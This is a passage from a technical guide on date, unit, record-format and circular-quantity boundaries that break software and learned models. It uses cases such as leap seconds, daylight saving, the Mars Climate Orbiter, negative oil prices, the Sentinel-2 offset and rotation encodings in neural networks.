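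The ITU's Recommendation TF.460-6 contains the procedure for leap seconds, and NICT expects the ITU to revise the recommendation. SYRTE (2025), the time and frequency department of the Paris Observatory, lists this revision among the ITU's remaining tasks, along with a progress report to the World Radiocommunication Conference of 2027. Radio stations that broadcast the difference between UT1 and UTC have until 2040 to update their code.

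Operators should also read Bulletin C, in which the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) announces whether a leap second is coming. *IERS Announces No Leap Second Will Be Added in June 2026*, a summary by the user speckx, quotes the notice for that month. IERS has usually given about five months' warning, so it would have needed to announce a leap second for the end of December 2026 in the summer. Explaining Science, writing in November, treats the 2016 leap second as the last. The next usual date, 30 June 2027, falls after the new limit takes effect.

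### Systems that assume a difference under one second

Abolishing leap seconds removes a boundary for most software but creates one for any system that uses UTC to estimate the Earth's rotation. Navigators with optical instruments used UTC this way in the 1970s. Dimarcq and Tavella calculate that an error of one second shifts a position by up to 400 metres at the equator. A ten-second error would shift it by over four kilometres. A telescope controller that made the same assumption would point off target by 15 arcseconds for each second of difference between UTC and time based on the Earth's rotation.

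Other systems use the difference but can represent only a limited range of values. Some radio stations transmit it in a code that covers only −0.9 to +0.9 seconds. According to the BIPM minutes, the plan is to keep this code for the fractional part and send the whole seconds by other means, while some stations will stop transmitting the value once it exceeds one second. A receiver that ignores the whole seconds would read a difference of 1.2 seconds as 0.2. The code runs out of range like the fields in the previous inventory, but no one can calculate the date in advance.

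The rule changes on 20 May 2027, but the boundary will not arrive that day because the difference does not jump. According to Explaining Science, the average day over the past 20 years was about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours. At that rate, the difference would change by 0.22 seconds a year and take about four years to grow from zero to 0.9 seconds. If days stay as short as they have been recently, it will take longer.

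For systems that point antennas, track satellites or compute the position of the sky, it is worth asking the supplier four things:

- Does the software read UT1, or does it treat UTC as UT1?
- How many digits can its field for the difference hold?
- Does any check reject a difference of one second or more as impossible?
- Does it read IERS notices automatically? IERS has agreed to change how it announces leap seconds, so a program that expects the old notice may fail.

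### Daylight saving time

Daylight saving time makes local clocks jump by much more than UTC ever has, twice a year in most places that observe it. In New York, clocks go from 01:59:59 to 03:00:00 on the second Sunday in March, so 02:30 does not exist on that date. On the first Sunday in November, they go from 01:59:59 back to 01:00:00, so 01:30 occurs twice. On 1 November 2026, the first 01:30 was 05:30 UTC and the second was 06:30 UTC.

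A program that receives a nonexistent time may reject it, move it forward or backward by an hour, or skip the task, and two components of one system may handle it differently. Repeated times are harder to notice because either interpretation is valid. Python's standard date library has a field called *fold* that records whether a repeated time is the first or second occurrence, but it defaults to the first. A program that never sets the field therefore places the whole second hour one hour too early.

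The local day lasts 23 hours when the clocks change in spring and 25 when they change in autumn, so "the same time tomorrow" and "24 hours from now" are different instructions. An agent should use the same clock time for a morning medicine reminder, but count elapsed hours to space doses evenly. For a recurring meeting, the program must store the local time and place rather than only UTC, because 09:00 in New York is 14:00 UTC in winter and 13:00 UTC in summer.

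The dates also differ between countries. The European Union and Britain change at 01:00 UTC on the last Sundays of March and October. New York is normally five hours behind London, but only four behind from 14 to 28 March 2027. Governments can also change their rules at short notice. Programs look up the rules in a time-zone database, and a device with an old version will apply the old rules. The inventory should record which version each component uses, since two components with different versions can place the same appointment an hour apart.

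### 29 February and day 366

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is also divisible by 100 but not by 400. Programs that check only for divisibility by 4 work from 1901 to 2099 but wrongly include a 29 February in 2100. A more common mistake is to calculate the date a year later by adding one to the year and leaving the month and day unchanged. Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed this way on 29 February 2012, when its software tried to create one-year security certificates with an expiry date of 29 February 2013. That date does not exist, so the certificates could not be created and new virtual machines failed to start.

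The last day of a leap year is a separate boundary. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune 30 music players froze because of a loop that converted a count of days into a year. The loop ran while the count was above 365, subtracting a year's worth of days each time, but in a leap year it subtracted only if the count was above 366. On day 366 the count was high enough to keep the loop running but too low to be reduced, so the loop never ended. The players had passed 29 February without trouble, so testing only that date is not enough.

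### Samoa's missing Friday

Samoa skipped Friday 30 December 2011 when its government moved the country to the other side of the date line, mainly to share working days with Australia and New Zealand. Samoan clocks changed from 10 hours behind UTC to 14 hours ahead. At 10:00 UTC on 30 December, local time jumped from the end of Thursday 29 December to the start of Saturday 31 December, while UTC continued without a gap.

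A program that counts by local date would show no sales, sensor readings or staff at work on 30 December, the day Samoa skipped. A check for missing data could mistake this for an outage, and a model that fills gaps could invent data for that day. A payment due on 30 December had no due date in local time. A program that accepts offsets only between −12 and +12 hours would also have rejected Samoa's new UTC offset. Such events are rare, but an agent can encounter this boundary years later when it analyses historical data.

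The following dates belong on an inventory drawn up in December 2026:

| Date | Change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2027 | New York skips 02:00 to 02:59 | Tasks and appointments in the missing hour |
| 28 March 2027 | London skips 01:00 to 01:59 | The same, and time differences with the US |
| 20 May 2027 | New limit on UT1 − UTC | Code that reads leap-second notices |
| 31 October 2027 | London repeats 01:00 to 01:59 | Duplicate tasks, negative durations |
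| 7 November 2027 | New York repeats 01:00 to 01:59 | The same |
| 29 February 2028 | Leap day | Anything that adds or subtracts a year |
| 31 December 2028 | Day 366 | Conversions from day numbers |
| Unknown | UT1 − UTC passes 0.9 seconds | Field widths and range checks |

### What ordinary date bugs look like

The famous failures give a skewed picture of what usually goes wrong. *It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen, Joukov and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader sample of 151 date and time bugs from open-source Python projects on GitHub, together with their fixes. It classifies each bug by the concept involved (such as time zones or leap years), the operation that went wrong (such as constructing a date or doing arithmetic with it) and the root cause. It also examines how severe the bugs were, how easy they were to detect and how large the fixes were.

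Time zones were the largest source of bugs. More than half of the 151 bugs involved constructing a date or time value incorrectly. Tests should therefore probably concentrate on the places where a program first turns text or numbers into a time, because correct arithmetic on a wrong value can still give a wrong answer.

The root causes often involved mistaken beliefs about how a library behaves. In Python, for example, subtracting noon in New York on 31 October 2026 from noon on 1 November gives 24 hours if both values carry the same time-zone object, but the real interval is 25 hours. Python's documentation describes this behaviour, but a programmer who has attached a time zone to both values could reasonably expect the library to account for the clock change. Converting both values to UTC before subtracting gives the right answer.

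Most of the bugs were in a single function and took only a few lines to fix. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that automated tools could find many of the common ones. Their sample contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so it does not show how often such bugs occur or how many remain. It probably underrepresents bugs that appear only on rare dates, because few people would have had the chance to report them.

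## List the units and record formats that can change meaning

Governments announce clock changes publicly, but a change of unit or record format may appear only in a supplier's release notes or go undocumented. The new numbers look much like the old ones and have the same field name and data type, so ordinary software accepts them.

Most numeric fields hold a stored number *n*, from which the receiving program calculates the measurement *x*:

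*x* = *an* + *b*.

For temperatures in tenths of a degree Celsius, the scale *a* is 0.1 and the offset *b* is 0. The field contains only *n*, while the scale and offset are in a specification or a programmer's head. If the sender switches to *a*′ and *b*′ and the receiver keeps the old values, the receiver calculates

*y* = (*a*/*a*′)(*x* − *b*′) + *b*

instead of *x*. A change of unit usually alters the scale, and a new zero point alters the offset. The meaning of a field also depends on the range of values it may take, the codes it reserves and the identifier that links it to a quantity. Any of these can change too.

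### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 in the best-known case of a wrong scale. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and regularly fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course, so software on the ground calculated the firing's impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

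According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the thruster firings by that factor. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed for the craft to pass 226 km above Mars. Later calculations put its closest approach at 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of about 80 km.

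The file passed between Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which ran the spacecraft from Denver, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which navigated it. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails about the firings. They began using corrected files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong. But their Doppler measurements could directly show only motion along the line between the craft and the Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line.

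The spacecraft's own software used the right units and sent its results to Earth. The navigators learned this only long after launch, and NASA's board thought comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. In a later summary, NASA (2009) blamed a verification process that never confirmed that the software met its requirements.

The specification was correct throughout, so an inventory with units copied from it would have listed newton-seconds and missed the fault. Some real values are therefore worth checking against an independent measurement of the same quantity.

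### The oil price that fell below zero

On 20 April 2020, the price of US crude oil for delivery in May fell from $17.73 a barrel to −$37.63. The pandemic had cut demand, and the storage tanks at the delivery point in Oklahoma were nearly full. It was the first negative price in the contract's 37 years, according to the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the US futures regulator.

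CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes how the broker's system for distributing market prices rejected negative prices as errors. Customers could not see these prices or enter orders to sell the contracts they held. The broker's credit system did not receive the prices either, so it overvalued these customers' accounts and did not automatically close their positions as it normally would have. The customers lost more than $82.57 million, which the broker repaid, and the CFTC imposed a $1.75 million penalty.

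A second fault appeared while the price was still positive. The broker normally required a deposit of $8,462.50 to open one of the affected contracts, but its software capped the deposit at the contract's value. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so the cap took effect once oil fell below about $8.46 a barrel. Customers could then open more than three times as many contracts as the normal deposit would have allowed. Testing only negative prices would have missed this fault, so tests should also cover values just before a boundary.

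Some formulas are undefined for negative numbers. Common option-pricing models, for example, use the logarithm of the underlying price. The exchange's clearing house switched to a model without logarithms on 22 April, a day after CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) announced the change.

Interactive Brokers had been warned about negative oil prices. Five days before the crash, CME Clearing's *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020) offered firms a place to test them and confirmed that all of its own formats supported them. Interactive Brokers had started changing and testing its software but had not finished. Natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe had already traded below zero in 2019, so an inventory could have listed zero as a boundary for energy prices at least a year earlier.

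### Values reserved for special meanings

The broker's price system in effect reserved every negative number for errors. Many record formats reserve values explicitly, for example by writing 9999 when a weather station has no reading. Suppose a day has 23 hourly readings of 20 °C and one 9999. A program that treats the code as a temperature calculates an average of 435.8 °C, which someone will probably notice. In a full year of hourly readings at 20 °C, a single 9999 raises the average by only 1.1 degrees, which could be mistaken for a warm year.

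Arithmetic can also hide a reserved value. If a program converts temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius before checking for missing readings, the missing-value code 9999 becomes 5,537 and the check misses it, so the check has to come before the conversion.

The opposite mistake happens when a true value equals the code. If a visitor counter uses 9999 as its fault code, the program discards a correct count on a day when 9,999 people come. The format may have worked for years before the museum's attendance rose that high.

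### Where to look

A field is most likely to change meaning where one organisation writes it and another reads it, where two software versions meet, and where data cross a national border. An agent that copies a number from one tool into another creates a border of its own. Some differences between countries are easy to catch and others are not:

| Value in the field | One reading | Another reading | Would a range check catch it? |
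|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2027 | 3 April in Britain | 4 March in the US | No |
| 10 gallons | 37.9 litres in the US | 45.5 litres in Britain | No |
| 1.250 | One and a quarter in the US | 1,250 in Germany | Often |
| Blood glucose of 5.5 | Normal, in mmol/L | Far too low, in mg/dL | Yes |

Larger unit errors are easier to notice. Confusing mg/dL with mmol/L changes a glucose reading by a factor of 18, which puts most readings outside the plausible range, but confusing US and imperial gallons changes the value by only about a fifth, which looks like ordinary variation.

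Searching the code is a quick way to start. Conversion constants such as 0.3048 (feet to metres) or 4.45 (pounds-force to newtons) show where a programmer expected to convert between units. Comparisons with −1, 999 or 9999 often indicate a reserved value, and a line that rejects anything below zero shows that the programmer assumed valid values are never negative. Plotting each field over time, separately for each supplier and software version, can reveal an undocumented jump in the values.

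For each field, the inventory should list the quantity, unit, scale, offset, permitted range and reserved values, along with the format version and who can change the format. Software that attaches units to values can enforce part of this record.

### A hospital changes its record system

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured how a new record format affected learned models in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive care records software with a system that used new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that had learned to use item 211 no longer received a heart rate, although staff still measured it. Strictly, these inputs disappeared rather than changed meaning.

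The team studied 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each lasting at least 36 hours. The models used seven demographic features and 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in the unit; 7.4 per cent did. The public dataset, MIMIC-III, hides the dates of treatment, so the team obtained special permission to use the year. In the main comparison, they trained each model on all the years before a given year and tested it on that year, starting with 2003.

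They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The team also trained versions of the models on 68 clinical concepts instead of the 181 original codes. Experts had grouped the codes by hand, so items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, and the team converted each group to a common unit. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one:

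| Model | Original codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that allows for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Medical care also changed over the decade, which could explain some of the fall. Comparing the columns controls for much of this, because both versions of each model made predictions for the same patients in the same years. If new treatments or a different mix of patients had caused most of the fall, grouping the codes should not have removed so much of it. The models that used the original codes also got worse abruptly in 2008, when the codes changed.

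The difference of 0.23 for the random forest is still only a rough estimate of the new codes' effect. Grouping also cut the share of missing values from over 90 per cent to 78 per cent, which might have made the model more robust to gradual change as well. Each figure comes from the model's worst year, which may differ between the two columns. The result also covers only one change at one hospital.

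With yearly retraining, the GRU-D began to recover after about two years of data from the new system, but most of the other models using the original codes did not recover quickly. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues found that random forests trained only on the previous year's data also had a sudden drop in performance at the change. Automatic grouping, which matched the codes by their written descriptions, helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM still performed poorly.

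A conventional test would have hidden most of this. When Nestor and colleagues mixed patients from all years at random, the random forest scored 0.82 on the original codes, but it averaged 0.76 when they tested it on future years. AUROC can also miss damage because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a change of unit added the same amount to every predicted risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off too often.

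### The Sentinel-2 offset of January 2022

More recent evidence comes from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph the Earth's land surface in visible and infrared light. Their image files store reflectance, the fraction of light that a surface reflects, as a whole number. Until January 2022, users divided this number by 10,000. Very dark surfaces can have slightly negative values after processing, and the old format cut these off. To keep them, the agency began adding 1,000 to every stored value on 25 January 2022. The correct conversion became

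reflectance = (*n* − 1,000) / 10,000.

A program that still only divides by 10,000 gets a reflectance 0.1 too high. This matters for the vegetation index NDVI, which compares near-infrared light (*N*) with red light (*R*):

NDVI = (*N* − *R*) / (*N* + *R*).

Take a green field with a true red reflectance of 0.05 and a true near-infrared reflectance of 0.30. The correct index is 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71. The outdated program reads 0.15 and 0.40 and calculates 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45. The error cancels in the subtraction but counts twice in the sum, so the program multiplies the true index by

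(*N* + *R*) / (*N* + *R* + 0.2).

The effect is therefore strongest over dark surfaces. Each wrong number is plausible on its own. For example, an index of 0.45 could belong to sparse or unhealthy vegetation. An agent that monitors crops might therefore report widespread damage beginning on 25 January.

In *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, Copernicus Australasia, a regional distributor of the images, warned users of a high risk to their processing and explained that a new metadata field would give the offset. Sentinel Hub, another distributor, called the new definition a breaking change in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat*, but promised that people who requested stored numbers would keep getting them in the old form unless they chose otherwise.

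This made the transition easier for Sentinel Hub's customers, but the same image could now have different stored values depending on where someone downloaded it. More than two years later, a user in the forum thread *Harmonization status for L1C and L2A on AWS* (2024) still could not tell whether to subtract 1,000 from the values in files on Amazon's cloud. Some values were already below 1,000, so subtracting would have made them negative.

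The date of an image does not show whether it contains the offset either, because the agency has since reprocessed its archive, finishing in 2024, and the older images now contain the offset too. A program that subtracts 1,000 only from images taken after January 2022 was correct when the change happened but gives wrong values for a reprocessed image from 2019. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, therefore advise map-makers to check the processing version in the metadata instead of the date. They also warn that changing provider between training and use can introduce a distribution shift, and that changes like these raise no error.

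### The break inside TerraMesh

The same offset caused trouble in TerraMesh, a public collection of more than nine million samples of satellite images and related maps. Researchers used the collection to pretrain TerraMind, a general-purpose model for Earth observation. *TerraMesh* (Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) reported adding 1,000 to images from before 2022 to match the new format. A later version of the paper instead describes removing the offset from the newer images. Either method should have put the whole collection on one scale.

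Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *EO-VAE* that the pixel values in the TerraMesh collection were not all on the same scale. The lowest values dropped sharply in late January 2022, from around zero to as low as −1,000. In Lehmann's blog post *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, the average after the change was 722 to 966 lower than the average before it in all 12 spectral bands.

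Lehmann attributes the gap to a failure to align the two periods. But the later values are lower, and the agency's change would have made them higher if nobody had corrected them. It seems more likely that someone subtracted 1,000 from images that a provider had already corrected. Differences in the places and seasons photographed could explain why the gap isn't exactly 1,000.

The subtraction also changed the value for pixels with no data, from 0 in Sentinel-2 files to −1,000 in the later TerraMesh images. A program that checks for zeros will miss these pixels and may treat them as very dark ground.

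To find out whether the break mattered, Lehmann and colleagues trained two versions of their own model, one on the data as published and one on corrected data. The model compresses satellite images and then reconstructs them. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better:

| Task | Published data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing Sentinel-2 images | 42.80 | 37.58 |
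| Reconstructing Sentinel-1 radar images | 37.23 | 35.22 |
| Sharpening low-resolution images | 21.60 | 22.17 |

Correcting the data made reconstruction worse and sharpening slightly better, but the team concluded that the correction made no statistically significant difference. The radar result is a reason for caution about the first row, because the score for the radar images fell by two decibels even though the correction did not change them. Something other than the correction probably contributed to the difference between the versions.

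The size of the gap may help explain why the model could handle it. In most bands, the gap was about half a standard deviation of the pixel values. Reconstruction is also less sensitive to scale, because a model can reproduce an image without identifying which scale it uses, but a model that estimates crop health from absolute reflectance depends on the correct scale.

The experiment did not test a model trained entirely on one scale and used on the other, which is what happens when a format changes after deployment. It also did not measure any effect on TerraMind. Lehmann hypothesizes that TerraMind may perform differently on images from before and after 2022.

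Blumenstiel and colleagues saw older models fail on newer images. They tried to label TerraMesh with a land-cover model trained on images from 2019 and a tree-height model that used images from 2020. The first predicted snow in deserts, and the second predicted negative heights for many trees. The team suspected that the training data covered too short a period, and that changes in the satellites' processing or in the atmosphere might be responsible. Adding a fixed offset or rescaling the images did not fix the predictions, so the 1,000 offset cannot fully explain the failures. A cloud-detection model trained on several different datasets worked well on images from every year.

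## Check how learned models treat angles, longitudes and other circular quantities

Headings, longitudes, wind directions, times of day and days of the year are all circular, and a learned model can mishandle any of them. Each has a boundary because its numbers have to start somewhere. The earlier boundaries in the inventory exist because a field is too short, a government moves the clocks or a supplier changes a format, but a circular quantity has one even when nobody changes anything.

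The headings 359° and 1° both point almost due north, but their plain average is 180°, or due south. The standard fix is to treat each heading as an arrow of length one, with the heading's cosine and sine as its coordinates, and average each coordinate separately. The cosines are both 0.99985 and the sines are −0.01745 and 0.01745, so the average arrow has coordinates (0.99985, 0) and points to 0°. Headings of 0° and 180° average to an arrow of length zero, which is correct because they have no meaningful average direction.

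In a learned model, the raw number can cause trouble as an input, as an output or in the score that guides training. The score is the easiest to fix. If the true heading is 359° and the model predicts 1°, subtraction gives an error of 358° instead of 2°, so training penalises a good answer heavily. Wrapping the difference *d* solves this:

((*d* + 180) mod 360) − 180.

For *d* = 358 the result is −2. The output is a harder problem.

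### Why one number cannot cover a full circle

Any continuous function that gives a rotation in a plane as one number is wrong by 180° for at least one input, as Xiang and Li proved in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020). "Continuous" means that the output never jumps when the input changes gradually, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Suppose a network looks at a picture of a compass and gives the needle's direction in degrees:

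1. Turn the needle slowly through a full circle. Let θ be its true direction, from 0 to 360, and *f*(θ) the network's output.
2. After the full turn, the picture is the same as at the start, so the output is too: *f*(360) = *f*(0).
3. Let *v*(θ) = θ − *f*(θ). This difference starts at −*f*(0) and ends at 360 − *f*(0), exactly 360 higher.
4. Because *f* is continuous, *v* passes through every value in between. A range 360 wide always contains 180, or 180 plus or minus some whole number of full turns.
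5. At the θ where *v* has that value, the output points in exactly the opposite direction to the needle.

The proof does not depend on the training data or the size of the network, so more data or a larger network can narrow the range of headings affected but cannot remove the error. Different labels can move that range. For example, labels from −180° to 180° move it from north to south.

Large errors confined to a narrow range of headings are hard to find by testing. Suppose a network is accurate except within 1° of north, where its output falls steadily from 359 to 1. The error exceeds 90° in half of that 2° band, or for one heading in 360. If training makes the band ten times narrower, the rate drops to one in 3,600. A test on 1,000 random headings would then miss these errors about three times out of four, even though a vehicle driving due north could stay inside the band for hours.

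The theorem has two practical exceptions. It applies only when the inputs cover a full circle, so a robot joint that cannot turn all the way around can avoid the problem. It also does not apply to a model that picks its answer from a list, such as 360 one-degree bins, because choosing the highest-scoring bin is not a continuous operation.

### Using more numbers than the quantity has dimensions

The usual remedy is to have the network output the angle's cosine and sine, then convert them to an angle with ordinary code. Both outputs change smoothly as the needle passes north. The converted angle still jumps from 359° to 0°, but the conversion is exact, so the angle jumps in one step without passing through 180°. Software that uses the angle must still handle this jump.

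Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, turned this into a general definition. An encoding is continuous if nearby rotations always get nearby numbers and some rule converts the numbers back to the rotation. A cosine and sine pair meets this definition, unlike a single angle.

Rotations in three-dimensional space need more numbers. Programmers often write them as Euler angles, which are three successive turns about fixed axes, or as quaternions, which use four numbers. Every quaternion describes the same rotation as its negative, so an encoding has to choose a sign, and somewhere the choice flips. Zhou and colleagues used a known result in topology to show that every encoding of these rotations in four or fewer numbers has a break somewhere. Five numbers are enough, but six are simpler:

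1. A rotation matrix has three columns, which show where the object's three axes point. The network produces the first two columns, or six numbers.
2. Ordinary code scales the first column to length one.
3. It removes any part of the second column that lies along the first, and scales the rest to length one.
4. It calculates the third column as the direction perpendicular to both.

Xiang and Li trained small networks to convert rotation matrices into each encoding and tested them on 100 million random rotations:

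| Encoding | Numbers | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler angles | 3 | 0.74° | 179.998° |
| Quaternion | 4 | 0.33° | 179.9995° |
| Five-number encoding | 5 | 0.08° | 0.43° |
| Six-number encoding | 6 | 0.02° | 0.09° |

The quaternion network's mean error of 0.33° would pass most acceptance tests, although the network was almost completely wrong for some inputs. For circular quantities, it is therefore worth asking a supplier for both the average error and the largest error, and where the largest occurred.

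Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern in a similar test. The continuous encodings never produced an error above 2°, while the others produced errors of up to 180° and had mean errors as much as 6 to 14 times higher. In a more realistic task, a network compared two sets of points from the surface of a model aeroplane and estimated how far it had turned. About 95 per cent of the errors were below 5° with the six-number encoding, whereas about 10 per cent were above 25° with Euler angles.

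Tests on images give a similar ranking, except that quaternions and Euler angles swap places when part of the rotation range is missing from training. Pravdová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024), in *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning*, trained networks on 8,000 pictures of an object made of five cubes. With the best training score for each encoding, the mean error was 1.99° for six numbers, 5.27° for quaternions and 9.82° for Euler angles. When they removed every training picture within 50° of one chosen rotation and tested only on that region, the errors rose to 5.90° for six numbers, 22.43° for quaternions and 18.45° for Euler angles.

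One discontinuous encoding, which gives an axis and an angle in four numbers, did fairly well in both tests, with errors of 3.46° and 7.94°. Using bins avoided the theorem but did badly, with mean errors between 9° and 38° in the first test. Pravdová and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance. On scans of real industrial bins, even the six-number encoding had a mean error of about 23° at best. A continuous encoding removes the jump, but a network can still be inaccurate for many other reasons.

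### Symmetric objects bring the problem back

Six numbers are not enough if the object looks the same from several directions. A plain rectangular table seen from above, for example, looks identical after half a turn, so a network may correctly give either of two opposite directions. Suppose its output starts at 0° and follows the table as it turns. If the output changes continuously and stays correct, it must reach 180° after half a turn. But the picture is then the same as at the start, so the output must be 0°. No continuous output can therefore be correct throughout, however many numbers it uses.

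A simple solution for an object on a flat surface is to encode the cosine and sine of twice the angle. Both correct directions then have the same code, so the network has only one target to learn.

Rotations in space are harder to encode. Xiang and Li proved that no continuous encoding works for an object with this kind of symmetry, and proposed an ensemble instead, in which the network produces several answers, each correct for part of the range, and a classifier chooses among them. Two answers are enough for an angle in a plane. For rotations in space written as quaternions, four are enough and three are provably too few.

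They tested this on two sets of points, one without symmetry and one that looks the same after half a turn about any of three axes. These are the largest errors:

| Output | No symmetry | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| One quaternion | 179.99° | 116.3° |
| One six-number encoding | 3.7° | 115.6° |
| Four quaternions and a classifier | 5.9° | 4.8° |
| Four six-number encodings and a classifier | Not reported | 3.1° |

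The ensemble still jumps when its classifier switches from one output to another. This jump is much safer, because both outputs can be correct at that point, but it can still cause unnecessary movement. If a robot gripper follows the estimated direction of a symmetric part, the estimate may flip by 180° between two camera frames, and the gripper would spin half a turn even though both estimates are correct. To avoid this, the control software should choose the equivalent direction closest to the previous one.

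### Shapes that cross the antimeridian

Map data have the same break at the antimeridian, where it affects areas as well as single positions. A marine reserve near Fiji might stretch two degrees, from 179° E to 179° W, between 16° S and 18° S. If a file stores its east and west edges as 179 and −179, a program that takes every longitude between those numbers gets a strip 358 degrees wide that covers everything at those latitudes except the reserve. An agent that uses this strip to check fishing permits would clear a ship inside the reserve and report one off Angola. Averaging the two edges to find the reserve's center would give longitude 0, in the Atlantic.

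The usual solution is to split the shape in two, with one part from 179 to 180 and the other from −180 to −179. GeoJSON, a widely used format for map data, recommends this. Another option is to measure longitude from 0 to 360, so that the reserve runs from 179 to 181, but this moves the break to the Greenwich meridian and causes the same problem for shapes that cross it in Britain, France and Ghana.

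Splitting also has side effects. A program that counts shapes will count the reserve twice unless both parts share an identifier. The cut also looks like a border, so a ship in the middle of the reserve can appear to be at its edge. Listing every shape whose longitudes span more than 180 degrees is a useful check on any set of training maps. Few real shapes are that wide, so most of those listed will be shapes that cross the antimeridian and were never split.

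A learned model can have a break like this internally, even if it never handles a map. *OneCanvas* (Baranowski, Chen and Nießner, 2026) adapts a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to understand rooms. It places features from many video frames on one panorama around a chosen viewpoint and gives the model each feature's longitude on a scale from 0 to 100. When the panorama's edge fell between two objects 15° apart, the model's error in estimating the distance between them rose from 0.14 to 1.23 metres. For objects 170° apart, the edge made almost no difference.

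This is because objects 15° apart are normally about 4 units apart on the scale, but 96 units apart if the edge lies between them. For objects 170° apart, the edge only changes the separation from 47 units to 53. The method lets its user turn the panorama, so an agent could keep the edge away from the objects it is working with.

### Weather models at the edges of the map

AI weather models offer the most evidence about circular quantities, because every global forecast has to handle weather that crosses the edges of the map. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather. Its usual grid has 1,440 columns of longitude and 721 rows of latitude, 0.25° apart. The first and last columns are neighbours on the Earth but lie at opposite sides of the grid. All 1,440 points in the top row are the North Pole, and points in the next row are about 120 metres apart, compared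 with 28 km at the equator.

Networks designed for photographs treat this grid as a flat picture. Many use filters that combine each cell with its neighbours, and at the edge of a picture they commonly fill in the missing neighbours with zeros. This creates a false boundary at the sides of the map. Stock, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *DiffObs*, trained a model to forecast each day's rain from the previous day's, and its output had a visible break at 180° longitude.

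Circular padding removes the artificial boundary at the map's left and right edges by copying columns from the opposite side. *Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) reports that its weather models produced an artificial break at the map edge when they had no information that longitude repeats, and that circular padding prevented it. Padding may not help every model, though. Stock and colleagues tried it together with the sine and cosine of longitude, and their model performed worse.

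The poles need different padding. A traveller who goes north over the pole along 30° E comes down along 150° W, so the cells beyond the top row must come from the opposite side of the globe. Wind components also change sign, because north becomes south. In the CREDIT developers' tests on two models, this kind of padding got a better total score than a simple reflection at every forecast length. In *KARINA* (2024), padding across the poles reduced errors near the pole on the first day, and the benefit had spread to the middle latitudes by the third, so an error at the edge of the map can affect forecasts far from it.

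FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022, had a different fault. It used a flat Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves and assumes that the picture repeats in both directions. This is right for longitude but wrong for latitude, because it makes the North and South Poles neighbours. *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators* (2023) traced false patterns at the poles to this false adjacency. *FourCastNeXt* (2024) also shows such patterns near the South Pole in FourCastNet's ten-day forecasts, but not in those of a modified version.

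*Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere. The resulting model, SFNO, produced physically plausible weather throughout a simulated year of 1,460 six-hour steps.

### What has changed in the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models handle the left and right edges of the map better, but developers still have to add the correction themselves. Many models use Swin, an image-processing method that compares cells within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. A shift can bring cells from the left and right edges into one window, where Swin normally blocks them from exchanging information. This makes sense for a photograph but not for a map of the globe, because those edges are next to each other on the Earth's surface.

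In *Searth Transformer*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the block between east and west but kept the one between north and south. In an otherwise identical model, this reduced the error for every variable and forecast length they compared. They reported global averages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from near the edge. They also describe Pangu-Weather, an earlier Swin model, as ignoring that longitude is circular. This appears to be a mistake, since *Pangu-Weather* (2022) explains that the model merges half windows from the two sides into one window.

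The model in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) and the pollution model in *AirMPA* (2026) also make nearly the same change. But joining east and west does not fix the crowding of cells near the poles.

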